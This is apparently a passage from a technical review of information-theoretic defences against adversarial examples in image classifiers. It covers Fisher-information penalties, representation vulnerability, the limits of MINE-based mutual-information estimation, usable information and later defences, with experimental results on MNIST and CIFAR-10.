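Yang and colleagues found that natural images of different classes lie far apart, so a network's output could barely respond to small changes at every photograph and still change abruptly in between. Training might not find such a solution, though. In the example, Φ rises with w to a peak of about 0.44 near w = 2.4 and then falls, so a heavy penalty might keep a network that starts with small weights from passing the peak and reaching the abrupt solution.

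Pensia and colleagues say their penalty has the same aim as adversarial training. Both are meant to produce features that withstand small ℓ₂ perturbations, but adversarial training searches the whole allowed region around each image for a high loss, while the penalty measures only the slope at the image itself.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

To train a network with the penalty, Pensia and colleagues used the variational bottleneck's kind of encoder, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of T. They combined the ordinary classification loss with β times the Fisher information, which for such an encoder works out to

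Σ ( ‖∇ₓμ‖² + 2‖∇ₓσ‖² ) / σ², summed over the coordinates

Penalising Fisher information limits how far a small change to the image can shift μ, which the variational bottleneck does not do. It also takes more compute, because training has to differentiate a quantity that already contains derivatives.

The experiments used two small networks trained on MNIST, one with a single linear layer and the other with two hidden layers of 100 and 20 units. The attack was FGSM at ε = 0.1, starting from ten random points for each image. Without the penalty, the single-layer network classified 14.31% of the attacked images correctly and the deeper one 2.6%. Raising β improved the single-layer network's accuracy under attack but lowered its standard accuracy. In the deeper network, accuracy under attack rose at first, then fell as the penalty began to destroy useful information.

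Pensia and colleagues plotted these gains only as multiples of the two starting values, on axes that run to about 2.5 and 10, so the best accuracies under attack were probably no higher than about 36% and 26%. Mądry and colleagues' larger, adversarially trained MNIST network was 89.3% accurate under a much stronger attack.

The Fisher information penalty compares more favourably with compression. When trained with the variational bottleneck instead, the single-layer network never exceeded 8% accuracy under the same attack, which is worse than with no bottleneck.

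FGSM is a particularly weak test of this method because it uses only the slope at the starting point, and the penalty is designed to reduce slopes at or near the images. Pensia and colleagues also attacked the deeper network with PGD. They report, without giving figures, that its accuracy was lower than under FGSM but followed the same relative trend as β changed. They also acknowledge that stronger attacks defeated their classifier. The penalty probably made these networks somewhat harder to fool, since the trend persisted under PGD, but the experiments do not show that it can produce a robust classifier.

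### A cheaper penalty for stereo matching

*ITSA* (Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2022) adapts the penalty for networks that estimate depth from a pair of photographs. Such networks often learn from computer-generated scenes, then fail on real ones because they rely on accidental properties of the artificial images. Computing the Fisher penalty for large images requires too much computation, so *ITSA* instead penalises the distance between a network's features for an image and its features for a copy altered slightly along the gradient of those features.

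The replacement works with deterministic features and needs no second derivatives. It also resembles a one-step attack on the features, so it is closer to adversarial training than the original penalty is.

In a preliminary experiment, they trained networks on MNIST and tested them on the same kind of digits over coloured backgrounds. Accuracy was 40.9% with ordinary training, 21.8% with the variational bottleneck, 52.8% with the Fisher penalty and 56.9% with their approximation. On ordinary MNIST digits, all four methods scored between 97.9% and 99.0%. The experiment tested unfamiliar images rather than adversarial ones, but it is further evidence that limiting sensitivity and limiting information have different effects on what a network learns.

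## Mutual information under the worst perturbation

Fisher information measures a feature's average sensitivity to very small changes. Zhu and colleagues instead measure how much information a representation loses when an attacker uses the full allowed perturbation in the most damaging way. Like Garg and colleagues, they define robustness without labels. This allows a robust representation to be trained on unlabelled images, but the measure doesn't show whether the information that remains after an attack is useful for classification.

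### Representation vulnerability

Let X be a random image and g a representation. An attacker who moves every image by at most ε turns the distribution of X into that of another random image, X′. The set of all distributions the attacker can reach in this way is known as the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε. The representation vulnerability of g is

RV(g) = I(X; g(X)) − min I(X′; g(X′)), with the minimum (strictly, the infimum) over all these distributions

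The second term is the worst-case information. RV(g) is never negative, because the attacker can always leave the images alone.

If g is deterministic and has finitely many possible outputs, I(X; g(X)) is the entropy of the output, and the attacker lowers it by making the outputs more alike. The earlier feature that outputs "pointed ears" for half the pictures and "floppy ears" for the other half carries 1 bit about the picture. Reversing every output would preserve that bit, but an attacker who can do this could also make the output "pointed ears" for every picture, leaving no information. The minimum includes this attack, so the feature has the highest possible vulnerability.

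Unlike the information bottleneck, the definition contains the attacker's norm and ε, so rescaling the inputs can change the vulnerability. Rescaling the representation cannot.

### What the measure gives for two Gaussian classes

Zhu and colleagues first analysed two equally common Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same shape, and features that report only the sign of w · x. By symmetry, the two signs are equally common and the feature carries 1 bit. Suppose a share p of all inputs lies close enough to the boundary for the attacker to move them across it. The best way to destroy information is to send all of these inputs to the same side, which leaves shares of (1 + p)/2 and (1 − p)/2. With H₂ for the entropy of a two-way split in bits,

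RV = 1 − H₂( (1 − p)/2 )

The next table applies this formula to the earlier example with two clouds and an ℓ₂ attack of size 1.

| Direction | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Inputs within reach of the boundary | Vulnerability, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 98.7% | 50.0% | 50% | 0.189 |
| 84° | 99.0% | 58.0% | 42% | 0.131 |
| 63° | 96.2% | 67.6% | 32% | 0.077 |
| 45° | 91.1% | 65.4% | 34% | 0.083 |

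In this example, vulnerability and robust accuracy rank the four directions in the same order. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues bounds the vulnerability using the adversarial gap G, the difference between the standard and robust accuracy of the best classifier that uses the feature. The gap is the share of inputs that are within reach of the boundary and correctly classified. At least half of the inputs within reach are correctly classified, so the share within reach, p, lies between G and 2G, and the vulnerability lies between 1 − H₂(½ − G/2) and 1 − H₂(½ − G). (The printed theorem mistakenly swaps these two limits.) For the 84° direction, which has a gap of 41 points, the limits are 0.125 and 0.564 bits.

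A classifier can have a small gap without being accurate. Suppose the inputs had a third coordinate with mean zero in both classes and a variance of 100. A classifier that used this coordinate alone would be right half the time. Only 8% of inputs would be close enough to its boundary for a perturbation to move them across, and the coordinate's vulnerability would be 0.005 bits, far below that of any direction in the table.

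### A limit on robust accuracy

For classes and representations of any shape, Zhu and colleagues derived a limit from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors to missing information. Let the label Y have K equally common values, let Ŷ be the label that a classifier predicts from g(X′), and let P be the probability that it is wrong. Someone who knows Ŷ and wants to know Y needs to learn whether the prediction is right, which takes at most ln 2 nats, and, if it is wrong, what the true label is, which takes at most ln K. Hence

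H(Y | Ŷ) ≤ ln 2 + P ln K

The left side equals ln K − I(Y; Ŷ). Rearranging gives

1 − P ≤ ( I(Y; Ŷ) + ln 2 ) / ln K

The prediction depends on the label only through the image and then the representation. No step of processing can add information about an earlier step, so I(Y; Ŷ) is at most I(X′; g(X′)). The attacker is free to choose the distribution that makes this smallest, and therefore

robust accuracy ≤ (worst-case information + ln 2) / ln K

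for every classifier that uses the representation.

With ten classes, ln K is 2.30, so a worst-case information of 1.08 nats limits accuracy to (1.08 + 0.69)/2.30, or 77%. With zero information the limit is still 30%, although a classifier without information about the image is right only 10% of the time. The limits are loose because they use ln 2 and ln K as upper bounds on the uncertainties. Using the exact uncertainties would lower the limits to about 72% and 10%.

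High worst-case information is therefore necessary for robustness, but it isn't sufficient. For example, an attacker might be able to make a network that outputs one of ten labels call every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and swap four other pairs of classes in the same way. Robust accuracy is then zero, but the output still shows which pair an image belongs to, whatever the attacker does. The worst-case information is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and the formula gives a limit of exactly 100%. The surviving information may also have nothing to do with the label, as with the earlier feature that separates indoor from outdoor photographs.

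### Estimating the worst case

The distribution of photographs is unknown, so Zhu and colleagues worked with a sample and let the attacker move each image in it separately. To estimate information they used MINE, which trains a second network, the critic, to score pairs of an image x and an output t:

I(X; T) ≥ E[ c(x, t) ] − ln E[ exp c(x, t′) ]

Here t comes from the same image as x, and t′ comes from an independently drawn image. The critic raises the right-hand side by giving high scores to matching pairs and low scores to the rest.

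Suppose there are only two images, equally likely, with different outputs. The output identifies the image, so the true information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Half of the independently drawn pairs happen to match. A critic that gives 2 to matching pairs and 0 to others reports

2 − ln( (e² + 1)/2 ) = 0.57 nats

and one with much larger scores for matching pairs would approach 0.69.

To find the worst case, the estimator alternates two steps on batches of 128 images. PGD moves the images within the allowed region to lower the estimate, and gradient ascent adjusts the critic to raise it. At the end, the method freezes the best critic and runs PGD once more on test images.

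PGD may lower the estimate by distorting the critic's scores without reducing the true information. If it lowers the critic's score for matching pairs from 2 to 1 in the example, the estimate falls from 0.57 to 0.38 nats, but the two outputs still differ and the true information is still 0.69. For methods that try to hide private attributes, *PASS* (2025) proves that lowering a learned lower bound on mutual information does not guarantee that the mutual information falls. The risk is greater here because the critic receives the perturbed image as well as the output, and is itself a neural network whose scores small perturbations may distort. PGD may also miss the perturbations that would destroy the most information. The result is thus neither an upper nor a lower limit on the worst-case information.

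Zhu and colleagues applied the estimator to the class scores of several CIFAR-10 networks. For ordinary networks, the estimated worst-case information and the robust accuracy were both close to zero, and the formula's upper limit on robust accuracy was about 30%. Adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies of about 50% and limits of about 75%. The highest worst-case estimate, 1.08 nats, came from a robust DenseNet. Across architectures and strengths of adversarial training, networks with lower estimated vulnerability tended to have smaller gaps between standard and robust accuracy.

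Without an attack, the class scores of robust networks also carried more information by this estimate, up to 1.75 nats compared with 1.25 for ordinary networks. Terzi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces information, but they counted only information that survives noise in the weights.

The same difference appeared inside a small network, where most of the 128 individual features in the second convolutional layer were less vulnerable after adversarial training. When the features of a layer depend on the image and not on one another, the layer's information is at most the sum of theirs. A single perturbation that leaves every feature with little information therefore leaves the whole layer with little.

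### Training an encoder without labels

A representation can be trained directly for high worst-case information, by solving

max over g of min I(X′; g(X′))

This comes from maximising I(X; g(X)) − β RV(g). Setting β = 1 cancels the ordinary mutual information and leaves only the worst case. Zhu and colleagues trained a small encoder with 64 outputs this way on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, then used labels to train a two-layer classifier on its outputs. For comparison, they trained another encoder to maximise ordinary mutual information. The attack was seven-step PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

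| Encoder | Training of the classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information | Standard | 58.77% | 0.22% |
| Ordinary information | Adversarial | 29.75% | 15.08% |
| Worst-case information | Standard | 62.54% | 14.06% |
| Worst-case information | Standard, stopped at its most robust point | 51.59% | 27.53% |
| Worst-case information | Adversarial | 52.34% | 31.52% |
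| Whole network trained with labels | Standard | 86.33% | 0.07% |
| Whole network trained with labels | Adversarial | 70.71% | 40.50% |

The new encoder raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 14.1% with a standard classifier, and from 15.1% to 31.5% with an adversarially trained one. The 31.5% is about three quarters of what the same kind of network achieved with full supervision. With an adversarially trained classifier, standard accuracy was also much higher on the new encoder than on the ordinary one.

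Compared with the early-stopping row, the standard classifier gained eleven points of standard accuracy and lost nearly half its robustness when training continued, although the encoder was the same. The encoder's output evidently still contained fragile features, and the classifier gradually learned to use them. This fits the theory, which requires robust information to be present but doesn't prevent a classifier from relying on other information.

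Results on other datasets were uneven. With an adversarially trained classifier, the new encoder reached 70.44% robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), compared with 77.59% under full supervision. The corresponding figures were 40.23% and 65.35% on SVHN, and 60.64% and 95.73% on MNIST. The ordinary encoder did far worse. On SVHN, the adversarially trained classifier on top of it scored 19.59% with and without an attack in all four runs, which suggests that it gave every image the same label.

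It is unclear whether the information objective is what makes the encoder robust. The training closely resembles adversarial training, since PGD alters the images at each step and the encoder learns from the altered ones. Another label-free objective might have worked as well with the same perturbed images, but Zhu and colleagues did not try one. Seven steps of PGD is also a weak test by current standards, so the true robust accuracies are probably somewhat lower than those in the table. But the differences are large, and a better attack is unlikely to erase them all.

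### Why the estimates are so low

The estimates themselves are hard to accept as literal values of mutual information. Suppose a deterministic network gives 10,000 distinct images 10,000 distinct outputs. Each output then identifies its image in principle, so for an image drawn at random from that sample, the mutual information between image and output is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Perturbing the images does not change this as long as the outputs still differ, even if only in the sixth decimal place. To reduce it, an attacker would have to make some outputs exactly equal, which PGD is not designed to do. Even for a single batch of 128 images, the true value would be ln 128, or 4.85 nats.

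By this count, both ordinary and robust networks carry 9.2 nats before and after a typical PGD attack, so neither looks vulnerable. The estimates of 1.75, 1.25 and 1.08 nats must therefore reflect how much information the critic extracted. With 9.2 nats in the formula, the upper limit on robust accuracy is far above 100%, so it places no constraint on accuracy.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, showed that the difficulty goes beyond any one estimator. Suppose a method takes N samples and reports a number that, for every possible distribution, is at most the true mutual information with 99% confidence. If N is at least 50, that number will almost always be at most

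2 ln N + 5

The proof relies on the fact that a sample cannot show how many rare outcomes exist. For any distribution with very many outcomes, one can construct another with only about 150N² outcomes that nearly always produces samples that look the same. The entropy of this second distribution is at most the logarithm of that number, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A method that avoids overestimating mutual information for either distribution must therefore report a low value for both. Guaranteeing 50 nats would take about six billion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes, from a related theorem, that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

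MINE has this problem in its second term. A mismatched pair that occurs less than once in N draws may score high enough to dominate the average of exp c, but the sample will often miss it. Zhu and colleagues justified their choice of MINE partly by a proof that its estimates converge as the sample grows. That proof does not give the number of samples needed, and McAllester and Stratos found an error in a separate theorem under which a manageable number would be enough.

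They also tested several estimators on pairs of correlated normal variables whose true mutual information is known. The estimators trained on 128 fresh samples at each of 3,000 steps, with settings tuned to bring the final estimate as close as possible to the true value. The alternative in the last column subtracts one estimated entropy from another, and its result is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true value. All figures are in nats.

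| True information | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

With the batch size that Zhu and colleagues used, MINE missed more than a third of the information even in the easiest case. A restricted critic and imperfect training are likelier causes of their estimates near 1 than the theorem's upper limit, which is 23.4 nats for 10,000 images. But errors as large as MINE's could easily produce a difference of half a nat between two kinds of network. Research on compression has had the same problem. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some studies found that networks compress their inputs during training and others did not, and that a 2022 meta-analysis concluded that the choice of estimator profoundly affected the results.

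### Information that a limited observer can use

The low estimates may still measure something worthwhile. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the observation that an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, which must also be free to ignore their input, and define the usable information from X to Y as

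I_V(X → Y) = min E[ −ln f(Y) ] − min E[ −ln f(Y | X) ]

Both minima are over predictors f in V, but only the predictor in the second sees X. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information.

Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². X determines Y, so their mutual information equals the entropy of Y, about 0.64 nats. But X and Y are uncorrelated, so X has no usable information about Y for linear predictors with normally distributed errors. Given X² instead, the same predictors can predict Y perfectly. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise points out that a network layer may encode the label in a form too nonlinear for a linear classifier to read.

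Usable information is also much easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that, for families of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. One of their experiments closely resembles the deterministic network. They generated videos of digits that moved according to fixed rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. When the predictors were a particular kind of image-generating network, nearby frames had more usable information about each other than distant ones, which was enough to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

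This reading makes better sense of Zhu and colleagues' estimates, although MINE does not compute exactly the quantity that Xu and colleagues define. An attack on an ordinary network scrambles its class scores so badly that a small critic can no longer match them with their images, while an attack on a robust network scrambles them less. This real difference between the networks explains why the estimates track robustness when the exact mutual information does not.

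However, the theorem does not hold for usable information. Its limit on robust accuracy depends on the rule that processing cannot add information, but processing can add usable information. If a network encrypted its outputs, the critic's estimate might be zero and the formula would limit robust accuracy to 30%, but a classifier that could decrypt them might be right every time. Similarly, in work on fairness, Xu and colleagues found that when representations were trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of networks, another family could often recover it. The 77% for the robust DenseNet is therefore not a proven limit, though a two-layer classifier is unlikely to extract much that the critic could not.

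### Later defences based on mutual information

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, argued that maximising information about attacked images could do harm, because some of it concerns the perturbation. They split it into two parts. With N now standing for the perturbation, and h for the network's class scores,

I(X + N; h(X + N)) ≈ I(X; h(X + N)) + I(N; h(X + N))

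Their training is meant to raise the first part, the "natural" information, and lower the second, the "adversarial" information. The approximation assumes that the two parts hardly overlap, but they overlap heavily because an attack computes its perturbation from the image. In a sample of 10,000 images with distinct perturbations and distinct outputs, the whole and each of the two parts equal 9.2 nats, so the parts add up to twice the whole.

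In practice the method does not depend on this equation. When Zhou and colleagues trained their estimators only to maximise information, the estimators gave similar values to natural and attacked images. They therefore retrained one estimator to give high values to natural images and low values to attacked ones, and the other to do the opposite. The retrained estimators are closer to attack detectors than to measures of information.

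The table shows the effect of adding them to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The second row is a baseline modelled on Zhu and colleagues' method. It combines adversarial training with maximising ordinary mutual information on attacked images. The figures come from a corrected version of the paper.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
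|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.39% | 42.38% | 39.01% |
| With ordinary information | 80.32% | 40.76% | 36.05% |
| With natural and adversarial information | 83.41% | 44.79% | 39.26% |

The method consistently helped, but its gain of 2.41 points under PGD shrank to 0.25 under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Added to TRADES and MART, it gained 0.68 and 0.46 points under AutoAttack, and on Tiny-ImageNet between 0.26 and 1.02. The baseline was worse than plain adversarial training on every measure, so maximising information about attacked images did not help when labels were already available.

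More recent work uses mutual information to strengthen the attack during training. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) argues that ordinary attacks leave some non-robust features undisturbed because they aim only to raise the loss. Its attack also minimises the mutual information between an image's features before and after the perturbation, so that training covers more of the non-robust features. For a deterministic network, the exact mutual information between the two sets of features would barely change, so any benefit must again come from the approximation.

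Measuring information about the label avoids some of these difficulties, because that information cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for two classes. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) estimates it for networks that distinguish real photographs from generated ones, and tracks the estimate on clean and attacked images during adversarial training. The estimate relies on the network's own predictions, so it probably adds little to what the loss and robust accuracy already show.

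*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives another reason for care in attributing robustness to information. It examines defences against attacks that recover private training data. Researchers widely believed that these defences worked by making a network depend less on information in its inputs. The study tested the defended networks with AutoAttack and found that better privacy correlated strongly with greater vulnerability to adversarial examples. It attributes the privacy to the networks' reliance on non-robust features, not to any reduction in information.
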